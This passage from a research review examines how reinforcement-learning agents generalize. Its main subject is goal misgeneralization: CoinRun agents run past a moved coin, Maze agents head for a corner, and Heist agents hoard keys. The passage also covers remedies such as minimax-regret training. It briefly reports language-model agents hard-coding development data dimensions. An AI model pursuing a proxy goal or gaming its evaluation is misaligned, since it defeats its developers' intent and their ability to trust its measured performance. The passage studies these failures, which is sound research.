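| Ninja | 4.33 | 5.15 | 3.5 |
| Jumper | 4.11 | 5.78 | 3.0 |
| Maze | 4.62 | 5.41 | 5.0 |
| CaveFlyer | 3.02 | 3.87 | 3.5 |
| Heist | 2.19 | 2.91 | 3.5 |
| Miner | 4.55 | 5.61 | 1.5 |

Level replay improved the score in all seven games, so the choice of practice matters even when a network generates it. The agents still averaged only about 0.18 on Procgen's own scale, and in Heist they did worse than an agent that never saw the screen. They did beat several other methods that learn only from recordings, and Güzel and colleagues describe their transfer to new levels as strong.

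The world model had also learned from only 200 levels. It can recombine what was in them, but Güzel and colleagues note that the quality of the imagined episodes depends on how diverse the recordings are. The experiment therefore doesn't show that imagined levels can replace additional real ones.

### Copying players who can't see the maze

An agent that has learned to search can use that skill in any maze, whereas one that has learned the shortest route through each training maze can't use those routes in a new one. In 2023, Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues found that exploratory behaviour carries over to new levels better than behaviour aimed directly at reward. In *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025), Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues tested the idea on human demonstrations.

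The study used *behavioural cloning*, in which a network learns to predict a person's actions from the images, without any reward. For Maze and Heist, people played 200 easy levels until there were 4,000 successful games. Some players saw the whole level. Others, the "blindfolded" experts, saw only the area around their character and had to explore. Both sets of recordings contained the full image, so the two networks trained on them differed only in whose behaviour they copied. Both networks had a memory, because searching depends on where the player has already been.

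Both networks scored about equally well on the training levels, close to the maximum. On new levels, the network that copied fully sighted players scored slightly lower as training went on, while the other kept improving.

The blindfolded players took an average of 52 steps per maze, against 29 for the fully sighted players, so their recordings contained more data. To test whether the extra data explained the result, Zisselman and colleagues ran another test with 100 training mazes. They trained one network on 2,000 games by blindfolded players and another on 4,600 games by fully sighted players, which made the number of steps equal. The network trained on the fully sighted players' games still overfitted.

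They also proved an upper limit on how far the copied policy can fall short of the best one. One term grows with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where *m* is the number of training levels and $I$ is how much information about the particular level the demonstrator uses, so halving the information has the same effect on this term as doubling the number of levels. But the limit also grows with the maximum length of an episode, which is 500 steps in Maze, so it is much too loose to predict actual scores.

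The same approach worked on a real robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. After training on two shapes, a network that copied ordinary demonstrators succeeded in 20% and 17% of its attempts with two new shapes. When the demonstrators couldn't see the shape of the hole, the success rates were 100% and 96%. Random noise in the demonstrators' video hides information less specifically, and with a moderate amount of it the rates were 96% and 79%. With the strongest noise, the demonstrators succeeded only 58% of the time, and the robot's success rates fell to 21% and 54%.

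Someone therefore has to find a blindfold for each new task that forces people to explore but still lets them succeed. The method also gives up speed, which matters little in Maze, where the reward is for reaching the goal, but would matter more in a game that rewards finishing quickly.

These results suggest that overfitting has a cause that better perception wouldn't remove. Both networks saw the full image, but one copied solutions to particular mazes, while the other copied a method for finding solutions. Reinforcement learning normally favors memorizing routes, because a memorized route earns the reward sooner.

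### Scores on 200 easy levels

Among the eight methods in Raileanu and Fergus's table, all tested under the same protocol, IDAAC scored highest on new levels, at 164% of PPO's score. Jiang and colleagues combined level replay with UCB-DrAC and reached about 176%, also after 25 million steps on 200 easy levels. However, each study used its own PPO runs as the baseline, and Jiang and colleagues tested on 100 new levels per game instead of the full distribution. Given these differences, a gap of 12 percentage points is too small to rank the two methods.

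The more recent *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* uses a method based on DQN that averages the predictions of several networks and resets a layer when a few of its weights grow disproportionately large. Again with 200 easy levels and 25 million steps, the method reached a mean normalized return of 0.40 on new levels, compared with 0.33 for PPO. It improved most in BigFish, Dodgeball and StarPilot, where rewards are frequent. Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult.

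The PPO score in that comparison comes from the Procgen paper, not from a new run. The new agents also play without random exploration, while Procgen's PPO agents sample their actions. The improvement from 0.33 to 0.40 is 21% on a scale that starts at the score of an agent without images, so it can't be compared with IDAAC's 64%.

The newest score may not be the highest. The winner of the 2020 Procgen competition reached 0.61 with 200 levels and only 8 million steps, although that average included four additional games and used the best of three runs.

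## Tests on levels the generator would not have produced

A new seed changes only the features that the generator randomizes. In CoinRun the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that has only learned to run right passes the held-out test as easily as one that seeks the coin. To tell the two apart, researchers need levels that the generator can't make.

### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents on CoinRun levels that Procgen's generator would not have produced. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels in the hard setting, 200 times as many levels as Procgen's standard test allows. They then moved the coin to a random place within the character's reach and tested the agents without further training. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past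 the coin to the end of the level.

Langosco and colleagues counted two outcomes separately, because a low score alone could also come from an agent that dies at the first monster and never gets the coin. If the agent died or got stuck, they called it a failure of capability, and they measured how often this happened on levels of the usual kind. If the agent reached the end of a level with a moved coin but missed the coin on the way, they called it goal misgeneralization, since an agent that gets that far can clearly play the game.

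Agents trained with the coin at a random place in only 2% of levels missed it far less often at test time, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

The agents might have been heading for the end wall rather than simply running right, because the coin normally sits next to that wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels in which the character could pass through the wall. In all 114 episodes in which an agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The network's value prediction, however, was highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it. Training had therefore given the policy and the value prediction different substitutes for the coin, although they shared most of one network.

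For simpler environments, the same researchers offer a formal way to separate lost skill from a changed goal. It compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a policy takes. One is that the policy is heading for some goal $R$, and the other is that it is a "device", a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action with no goal in view:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

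The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. A policy counts as misgeneralizing its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$. In a 20-by-20 grid, a path that led straight to the goal's old position was about 8 million times as probable under $p_{\text{agt}}$ as under $p_{\text{dev}}$. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the calculated probability that it was goal-directed was only 7%. The researchers scripted these paths themselves, so the calculation shows only that the definition works on clear cases. They acknowledge that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun, they diagnosed goal misgeneralization by watching where the agents went.

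In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add to the definition that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new setting. They suggest calling an agent capable if a little extra training would make it do the task well. Without the capability condition, an agent that had never learnt to jump backwards for a missed coin might count as pursuing the wrong goal when it merely lacked a skill.

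### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it often. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, trained an agent on 100,000 ordinary levels, again for 200 million steps, and tested it on 50,000 levels with a moved coin. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, only slightly more often than a script that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, which got it in 55.50%.

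The test used so many levels that chance in choosing them can't explain the difference of 3.63 percentage points. But the agent, unlike the script, has learnt to avoid monsters and lava, so it survives longer and passes more coins, whether or not it is interested in them. Armstrong and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the difference. They also watched the agent jump endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

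A better control is to hide the coin from the same agent, so that its skill at running and jumping is unchanged. Shah and colleagues did this when they repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory and almost 100 million training levels. Their agents also ran to the end of the level, and scored nearly the same whether or not the coin was visible. Langosco and colleagues also used an invisible coin as a baseline. Their agents missed a visible coin somewhat less often than the baseline implied, so they may have been slightly attracted to it. Across the three studies, most of the coins that agents collected seem to have been already on their path.

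### Why 100,000 levels did not help

Compare two policies of equal skill, one that seeks the coin and one that runs right. On every level *c* that the unmodified generator can make, they end up in the same place, so

$$J(\pi_{\text{coin}}, c) = J(\pi_{\text{right}}, c)$$

Both policies therefore have the same generalization gap, however many seeds there are.

If a fraction $\alpha$ of levels distinguishes the two policies, a random set of *n* levels contains no such level with probability $(1-\alpha)^n$. With $\alpha = 0.02$ and 500 levels, this probability is about 0.004%, and the set contains ten such levels on average. With $\alpha = 0$, the probability is 100% for any *n*, so even a hundred thousand levels with the coin at the far right provide no evidence about what the agent would do with a coin elsewhere.

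When two policies earn the same reward in training, something other than the reward determines which one the agent learns. Langosco and colleagues expect the agent to learn a substitute goal if it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or if the agent makes progress on it more often. Running right meets the first condition because the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin. In the linear control problem of Song, Jiang and colleagues, different policies could also earn the same reward in training, but the irrelevant features differed between levels, so held-out levels exposed the policies that used them.

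Training on many levels may be necessary for this failure. An agent trained on only 100 CoinRun levels often fails on new ones even with the coin in its usual place, so it might not get far enough to run past a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues list two prerequisites for goal misgeneralization. The training set must be varied enough to teach robust skills, and there must be a substitute goal that coincides with the reward in training but not afterwards. Training on more seeds teaches the skills but doesn't remove the substitute goal.

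### Corners, gems, keys and shields

CoinRun might be a special case, since its levels all run in one direction. Langosco and colleagues therefore trained an agent on a modified version of Procgen's Maze in which the cheese, which gives the reward, was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to a random place, the agent still went to the corner.

They then widened the area in which the cheese could appear during training. The agent did better on fully random mazes as the area grew, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large. In CoinRun, by contrast, placing the coin randomly in 2% of levels was enough to improve the agent greatly. One possible reason is that an agent that heads for the corner first wastes only a few steps if the cheese is always nearby, while a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin may lose the whole reward. Another is that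 the random coins could appear anywhere, whereas the cheese stayed in one part of the maze.

In another version of Maze, the agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way to the gem. Nothing in its training determined whether colour or shape mattered, so the agent had learnt the wrong goal only if the designers wanted it to reach lines rather than yellow things.

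An agent can also learn to pursue a means to the intended goal as if it were the goal itself. In an adaptation of Heist, agents earned a reward for each chest they opened and needed one key per chest. The training mazes contained twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key let an agent open more chests. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was carrying.

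Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure by making test episodes longer than training episodes. In their game, the agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point when a monster catches it. A shield earns no points, but it destroys one monster before being used up. There are almost always monsters around in the first 25 steps, so shields are worth having. Agents trained on 25-step episodes and tested on 200-step episodes kept collecting shields after most of the monsters were gone, and got fewer apples than agents trained on the long episodes. Training on 100-step episodes removed the problem. The starting positions always came from the same generator, so testing on new seeds with the usual episode length would not have exposed the failure.

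### From generated levels to hand-made ones

Levels that a person designed without the generator provide a broader test than the moved coin, which checks for one suspected shortcut. Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018), in *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, used such levels from four simple games based on commercial ones. Each game came with five hand-made levels, which the researchers studied before writing a generator for that game. The generators have a difficulty setting between 0 and 1 that controls the size of some levels, the number of objects and the complexity of the layout.

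They used A2C, a relative of the A3C algorithm from the maze study. Some agents trained on one or four hand-made levels, and others got a newly generated level in every episode. For some of the latter, the difficulty stayed at 1. For others, it started at 0, rose by 0.01 after each win and fell by 0.01 after each loss. These are mean scores in Zelda, where the player has to find a key and leave through a door while avoiding or killing enemies, after 60 million training steps:

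| Training levels | Generated levels, difficulty 1 | Hand-made level 0 | Hand-made level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made level 0 | 0.51 | 6.97 | -0.58 |
| Hand-made levels 0 to 3 | 2.37 | 6.95 | 1.91 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 3.56 | 2.40 | -0.62 |
| Generated, rising difficulty | 4.28 | 2.67 | 0.96 |
| None (random play) | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Highest possible score | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

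The agents that trained on one hand-made level nearly mastered it but did worse than random play on level 4. Those that trained on generated levels did best on other generated levels. On hand-made level 4, however, agents that trained on only four levels by the same designer did better than agents with an endless supply of generated ones. This comparison is only suggestive, because it involves a single level and four training runs per method.

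Results varied widely between games. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and avoids bullets, the agent trained at difficulty 1 earned 63% to 67% of the highest possible score on generated levels and 45% to 76% on the hand-made ones. Its skill transferred well, although this result comes from a single training run. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, agents trained with rising difficulty won 57% of the hardest generated levels but none of the five hand-made levels, a failure that testing only on new seeds would have missed.

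Justesen and colleagues checked how well the generators covered the hand-made levels by generating 1,000 levels per game, reducing each level to two numbers that preserve as much of the variation in layout as possible, and plotting them with the hand-made ones. The plot explains why agents failed on level 4 of Frogs, which has a river in the starting row, a layout the generator never makes. But the agents also lost on the other four hand-made levels, which lay near a cluster of generated ones. In Boulderdash, a digging game, all five hand-made levels lay far from the generated ones, yet agents trained at difficulty 1 clearly beat random play on all five. Two numbers leave out most of what makes a level hard, so closeness in such a plot does not reliably predict how well an agent will play.

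### Inside and outside the training range

Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used physical properties such as mass and friction to distinguish *interpolation*, in which the test values lie within the training range, from *extrapolation*, in which they lie outside it. It is harder to define how far a new platform level lies from the training levels, because a platform level has no natural position on a scale.

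Packer and colleagues created three versions of each of six control tasks. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot has to walk 20 metres. The default version sets the motor power to 0.75. The random version draws it from 0.60 to 0.90 at the start of each episode, and the extreme version draws it from 0.40 to 0.60 or from 0.90 to 1.10. The density of the robot's torso and the friction of its joints vary in the same way. They trained agents on each version, tested them on all three, and measured success rates instead of returns.

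Their interpolation score is the success rate of agents that trained and tested on the random version. It corresponds to testing on held-out seeds. Their extrapolation score combines three success rates into a geometric mean, the cube root of their product:

$$\text{Extrapolation} = \sqrt[3]{s_{\text{D}\to\text{R}} \cdot s_{\text{D}\to\text{E}} \cdot s_{\text{R}\to\text{E}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{D}\to\text{R}}$ is the success rate after training on the default version and testing on the random one, and E stands for the extreme version. With hypothetical rates of 60%, 20% and 30%, the score is 33%. If any of the rates is zero, the score is zero. The table gives averages over the six tasks for networks without memory. After an initial phase, the EPOpt method trains only on the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns.

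| Algorithm | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | 78.1 | 76.6 | 63.7 |
| PPO | 78.2 | 70.6 | 48.4 |
| PPO with EPOpt | 85.4 | 85.2 | 59.3 |

PPO and A2C did equally well in the default version, which gives the usual score, but differed by about 15 points in extrapolation. The decline was steepest in Hopper, where PPO succeeded in 86% of default episodes but scored 40% for interpolation and 10% for extrapolation.

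Packer and colleagues conclude that ordinary algorithms generalize better than methods designed to improve generalization. EPOpt is a partial exception because it improved PPO's scores in the three tasks with continuous actions. But it lowered them in the other three, and with A2C it generally failed to learn even the default version of the tasks.

The extrapolation score is a rather imprecise measure. Two of its three parts come from agents trained without any variation, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that varied training fails to carry over to more extreme values. In the extreme version of Hopper, power, density and friction are all outside their training ranges at once, so if the robot falls, it's impossible to tell which of them caused it.

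### The case against seeds alone

Kirk and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks that rely entirely on procedural generation, where researchers control only the number of training seeds. If a new method raises the average score on held-out Procgen levels by 5%, the agent might have become better at ignoring backgrounds, handling unfamiliar layouts or timing its jumps. The score doesn't show which, and a researcher who wants to work on only one of these skills can't test it in isolation. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a purely procedural approach is not conducive to progress.

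They use friction and gravity to show what control over individual factors would allow. In training, friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1, or gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1. Setting both to 0.5 tests *combinatorial interpolation*, because the agent has met each value but never the two together. Setting friction to 0.2 tests extrapolation. With seeds alone, researchers can't set up either test, and can't easily check whether a new level contains a new combination.

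Kirk and colleagues recommend keeping generators, which are often the only practical source of enough varied levels, but combining them with settings that the researcher controls. In Obstacle Tower, a three-dimensional climbing game, a generator lays out the floors while the researcher chooses their visual appearance. In MiniHack, based on the dungeon game NetHack, researchers can describe a level in as much detail as they like and leave the rest to a generator.

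The objection is to using the seed as the only control, not to procedural generation itself. A seed determines the values of many separate factors, but the program doesn't let users set them directly. Tan and colleagues later had to rewrite Procgen to expose these factors, which fits the complaint that such tests require significant effort. Langosco and colleagues also had to modify CoinRun to move the coin.

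That experiment could not have been run using only the original generator's existing settings, because none of them controls the coin's position. Someone first had to suspect that the position mattered. A test with controlled factors covers only the factors its designers thought of. Hand-made levels complement such a test because they can differ in ways that nobody listed, although failures on them are harder to explain.

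### Widening the generator

Once researchers know about a shortcut, they can make the generator produce levels in which it fails. This works well in CoinRun. Shah and colleagues let the coin appear anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the training levels, and the agents then found coins anywhere in a level. The agents had to extrapolate, because most test positions were far outside the training range. They succeeded because even a small variation in training made running to the end fail in some levels.

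Shah and colleagues regard more varied training as a natural remedy, but say it is hard to anticipate every relevant kind of variation. A great many features of a training environment stay constant, and most are probably harmless, but nobody knows what fraction would cause trouble if they changed. Many known examples of goal misgeneralization don't help estimate that fraction, because researchers designed them to show the problem.

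Armstrong and colleagues tried to do without rewards from the new levels. Their agent first recorded images from 50 levels in which the coin had been moved. A proprietary algorithm called ACE compared these with the training images and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person chose between them by looking at two pictures, and the agent then trained with the chosen reward for 100,000 steps in the new kind of level. It got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent that pursued the average of the two candidates, with no human choice, got it in 65.42%.

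Both results are better than the standard agent's 59.13%, even though the agent that achieved them received no true reward in the new levels. But the test wasn't zero-shot, since that agent had practised with moved coins, and it still missed more than a quarter of them. The paper's subtitle, "Solving Goal Misgeneralisation", therefore overstates the result. The method is also proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check it.

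### Choosing training levels adversarially

If a generator can make revealing levels but rarely does, another option is to search for them during training. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a search guided by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the policy actually gets:

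$$G(\pi, c) = \max_{\pi'} J(\pi', c) - J(\pi, c)$$

An agent that runs past a coin it could have collected has high regret on that level. Regret is a better guide than low return for choosing training levels, because a level that no agent can finish gives a low return but no regret, and training on it would waste time.

Ordinary training maximizes the average return, so an agent loses little by failing on rare levels. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the coin is out of its usual place in 1% of training levels. An agent that never looks for the coin falls at most 0.01 short of the best average return, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best may produce that agent. If the coin were moved in 99% of levels, and missing it lowered the return by more than 0.8, the same agent would fall more than 0.79 short. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a more general result. If the share of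 levels that distinguish the substitute goal from the intended one is no larger than the training tolerance $\varepsilon$, a policy that pursues only the substitute goal can count as fully trained.

The alternative is to have an adversary choose the mixture of levels $\Lambda$ on which the policy has the most regret, and to train the policy to keep that regret small:

$$\min_\pi \; \max_\Lambda \; G(\pi, \Lambda)$$

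A policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum is hard to find, but it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any other mixture of the available levels. This follows almost directly from the definition if the policy can observe which level it is in, because the minimum worst-case regret is then zero and the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ on every level.

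Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in generated grid worlds, including a maze in which a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in one corner. Agents trained on levels from a fixed distribution misgeneralized. The adversarial methods adapt the choice of levels to the agent, as Prioritized Level Replay does, but they aim to maximize its regret. They were more robust, and the more advanced ones failed less often. However, they did not always find a policy with minimal worst-case regret, so the guarantee does not always hold in practice.

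The theorem about ordinary training describes only what can happen. When just 2% of CoinRun's training levels had the coin in a random place, an agent could also have ignored the coin and lost little reward, yet those levels greatly reduced the problem. Adversarial selection should matter most when levels that reveal the problem are much rarer than 2%.

The adversary can't help when the revealing levels are missing. In the unmodified CoinRun, an agent that runs right has no more regret than an equally skilled agent that seeks the coin, so the adversary can't use regret to find a level that separates them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train in the revealing levels and that the reward there is correct.

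### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) used 108 maze agents to study which feature an agent follows when training leaves the choice open, as it did with the yellow gem. Each agent trained with PPO to reach an object of one colour and shape, such as a red cross, and most then trained on a second object. Every episode took place in a new maze, so the agents couldn't rely on memorizing a fixed set.

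They then placed two objects in a maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair. Some objects had a colour or shape that no agent had trained on. The agents could have behaved erratically, since their reward had never depended on such choices. To measure how consistent they were, Brown and Young gave each object a score $u$ and modelled the probability that an agent prefers object *A* to object *B* as

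$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}$$

If an agent picks a cross over a ring 73% of the time and a ring over a diamond 73% of the time, the scores differ by about 1 in each pair. The agent should then pick the cross over the diamond 88% of the time. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the remaining pairs. Their predictions were right in 89.73% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing.

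Shape tended to influence the agents more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the yellow gem. The studies used different objects, image sizes and training lengths, any of which might explain the difference. For example, a thin diagonal line may be a less distinctive shape than a cross. Whatever the reason, the gem result doesn't support a general rule that such agents follow colour.

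Agents trained on one object and then another also kept favouring features of the first, even when these were no longer related to the reward. If the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and agents learned weaker preferences for new features. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross should come to value crosses even more, but black less than if the first object hadn't been a cross. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the final preferences significantly.

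Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training sequence. They report good accuracy, including for types of sequence the model was not fitted to. If such predictions worked in richer games, they would help researchers choose which constants to vary. So far the evidence comes from small mazes with a few colours and shapes.

### What Procgen's standard test keeps constant

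Procgen's standard test leaves at least three things unchanged between training and test levels.

- **The rules of each game.** A monster that kills on contact in training does so in every test level, and each button keeps its effect.
- **The reward.** A coin is always worth 10 points, and a gem never becomes something to avoid.
- **The absence of other learning agents.** Enemies follow a program, and none of them adapts to the player.

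Procgen is typical in this respect. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues surveyed, 42 vary the starting state and 29 vary what the agent sees, but only 19 vary how the environment responds to actions and only 20 vary the reward. They explain that rearranging objects or changing their appearance is easier than building a simulator with adjustable rules.

Some of these constants are reasonable in a zero-shot test, which is fair only if the information the agent needs is available. For example, if coins became harmful without any visible sign, no agent could know it before touching one.

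Shah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed from episode to episode. During training, a partner often showed it the right order, and the agent learnt to follow the partner. The researchers then replaced the partner with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following and did far worse than a random policy, although its observations included the penalties it was receiving.

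That partner still followed a fixed program, so a designer could add several kinds of partner to the generator and hold some back for testing. A partner or opponent that learns is harder to include because its behaviour changes in response to the agent's. This leaves no fixed distribution of situations from which to draw both training and test levels.

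## Generated tasks and unseen games for language-model agents

Agents in Procgen start with random weights, so experimenters know every level an agent has played. Language models, the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, have had much more training before they are tested. During *pretraining*, they learn to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, much of it from the web. Developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming questions whose answers a program can check. A model can memorize a fixed set of questions just as an agent can memorize a fixed set of levels, so researchers have begun to generate questions as well as levels.

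### Questions from a generator

*REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) presents a library of over 100 task generators, each with a program that checks the answers. In one task, the model lists the numbers in a square grid in spiral order, starting at the top left. The generator picks a size, fills the grid with random digits and computes the correct answer. Other tasks include small sudokus, logic puzzles about liars, and shortest paths through a grid. Unlike Procgen's seeds, the generators' settings control individual features, so a researcher can make the grids larger without changing anything else.

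The model trains with GRPO, a relative of PPO. It writes several answers to the same question, and the checker gives each answer a reward $r_i$. The algorithm then makes each answer more or less probable according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In some of the experiments, a correct answer earns 1 and the right format earns 0.2. If the model writes four well-formatted answers and one is correct, the rewards are 1.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The correct answer gets an $A_i$ of about 1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four are wrong, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question, which is one reason adjustable difficulty is useful.

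Stojanovski and colleagues write that no two generated questions are identical, and that this removes concerns about memorization. That can't be true of every task, because the prime factorization task uses numbers from 2 to 1,000 by default and so has only 999 possible questions. If the generator picks numbers uniformly, a model that has trained on 1,000 questions will already have seen about 63% of newly generated ones. A wider range solves the problem, but somebody has to check the range for each task.

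*RLVE* (2025) describes a similar suite of 400 environments. Its designers use problems such as sorting, even though an ordinary program solves them far more reliably than a language model, because they want the model to learn the reasoning involved.

### What the training carried over to

In the experiment closest to Procgen's held-out test, a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was trained to spell words backwards. One copy started with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones when its performance exceeded 70%. Another trained on words of all lengths from the start. The first copy did better on 500 held-out examples, even with the longest words.

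Both copies went through their training data only once, so they had far less chance to memorize it than CoinRun agents that replay the same levels. The experiment compares two orders of practice and doesn't measure the gap in performance between training words and new ones.

To measure transfer between tasks, Stojanovski and colleagues trained the model on several tasks from one category and tested it on another from the same category. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic and from 0 to 3.3% in games. Each test had only 50 problems, so the standard error is about 7 points for a success rate near 50%. They take the result in games as a sign that training can create entirely new abilities, but 3.3% is fewer than two problems out of 50.

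They also tested each model on categories it had not trained on. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent, with a dash where they report no result.

| Tested on | Before training | Trained on algebra | Trained on algorithms | Trained on logic | Trained on games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 23.8 | – | 52.9 | – | 45.6 |
| Geometry | 0.8 | – | 23.2 | – | 6.8 |
| Cognition | 11.6 | – | – | 24.9 | 24.7 |
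| Graphs | 19.8 | – | – | 28.9 | 22.5 |
| Games | 8.4 | 9.2 | – | 7.6 | – |
| ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 | – | – | 4.3 |

Several of these gains are large, although scores fell on the ARC puzzles, which require finding the rule behind a few example grids. Part of the improvement may come from learning the answer format. The model gets no credit for a correct answer written in a form the checker doesn't recognize, and training in any category could fix that. A control group trained only on the format would help separate this effect from the rest of the improvement.

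Formatting matters less on established benchmarks, where the models started from much higher scores. After training on generated mathematics tasks, Qwen's score rose from 48.5% to 58.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only from 76.2% to 76.7% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. The benefit evidently depends on the model as well as the tasks, since another small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, gained only 1.1 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, which is within the range of chance.

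Stojanovski and colleagues also gave existing models harder versions of the same tasks. Accuracy dropped sharply, by 72% on code and 26% on algorithmic tasks for OpenAI's o3-mini. The researchers suggest that models may be applying solution templates instead of reasoning robustly. But longer answers also give a model more chances to make mistakes. A model that copies each number in the spiral task correctly 99.9% of the time would get a whole 10-by-10 grid right in 90% of cases but a 50-by-50 grid in only 8%, using the same method.

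### Generated research projects

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to research. Their generator, DiscoGen, gives a language-model agent a machine-learning program with one or more components missing, such as the formula for the error that training minimizes. The agent writes the missing code and can try it on some datasets. DiscoGen then tests the code on other datasets, creating the files for that test only after the agent has finished.

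For a research field with *m* replaceable components, *d* datasets and *b* versions of the program, the number of possible tasks is usually

$$N = 6\,b\,(2^m - 1)\,(3^d - 2^{d+1} + 1)$$

The factor of 6 is the product of three possible goals (a better score, less time or less energy) and two starting points (an empty component or a working one). The next two factors are the number of program versions and the number of ways to choose which components to replace. The last factor is the number of ways to assign each dataset to development, testing or neither, with at least one dataset for development and at least one for testing. Six components, 13 datasets and three versions already give about 1.8 billion tasks.

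There are about 99 billion tasks in total, but 98% of them belong to one field, multi-agent reinforcement learning, while the median field has about 60,000. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing the field before the task to avoid this imbalance. The number of tasks also greatly overstates their variety, because all of them recombine about 60 components and 97 datasets.

On a fixed selection of tasks, three language models produced working code in 52% to 66% of attempts. Some failures were obvious overfitting, where the agent had written the dimensions of the development data directly into its code. The standard algorithms outperformed all three models overall, and their lead was slightly larger on the hidden datasets. Goldie and colleagues call this a sign of overfitting, though the increase is small compared with the uncertainty.

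In another experiment, a second language model rewrote the agent's instructions 30 times to improve its results, using either a single task throughout or 5, 10 or 30 different ones. The table shows the agent's ratings on the hidden datasets, using the Elo scale from chess.

| Tasks used to improve the instructions | Fields used for tuning | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 978 | 994 |
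| 10 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

This resembles a generalization curve, although the model's weights did not change. In the fields used for tuning, the 102-point rating difference between 1 and 30 tasks corresponds to winning about 64% of comparisons. In the other fields, the difference is 41 points, or about 56%, and the confidence intervals overlap. Ratings on the development datasets showed no such trend, so only testing on hidden datasets revealed it.

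### Thousands of games by human designers

A generator of questions or research tasks keeps some things constant, just as CoinRun's generator never moves the coin. A collection of games by many different people varies much more, including the rules. Earle, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *PuzzleJAX*, built such a collection from PuzzleScript, a free tool for making puzzle games on a grid. Each game is a text file that contains both its rules and its levels. In Sokoban, where the player pushes crates onto targets, one rule is enough to describe the pushing:

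`[ > Player | Crate ] -> [ > Player | > Crate ]`

A game might have the rule that if the player moves towards a neighbouring crate, the crate moves in the same direction. Earle and colleagues collected over 26,000 game files, many of them drafts of the same game, and counted more than 2,500 distinct games. Their software runs these games fast enough for reinforcement learning and can also run newly invented ones.

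In preliminary tests on a small selection of games, a simple search through possible moves completely solved half of them and generally beat both reinforcement learning and language models. The language models were given the rules and a text map of the level, but had no record of their earlier moves and couldn't undo a mistake. Earle and colleagues say that this set-up may suit language models poorly and that the results need updating with newer ones. The reinforcement learning agents trained on the levels of the game they were playing, so their scores don't measure generalization to new games. The collection could be used to test that, but its games come from public web pages that may have been in a language model's pretraining data.

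### Hidden games in ARC-AGI-3

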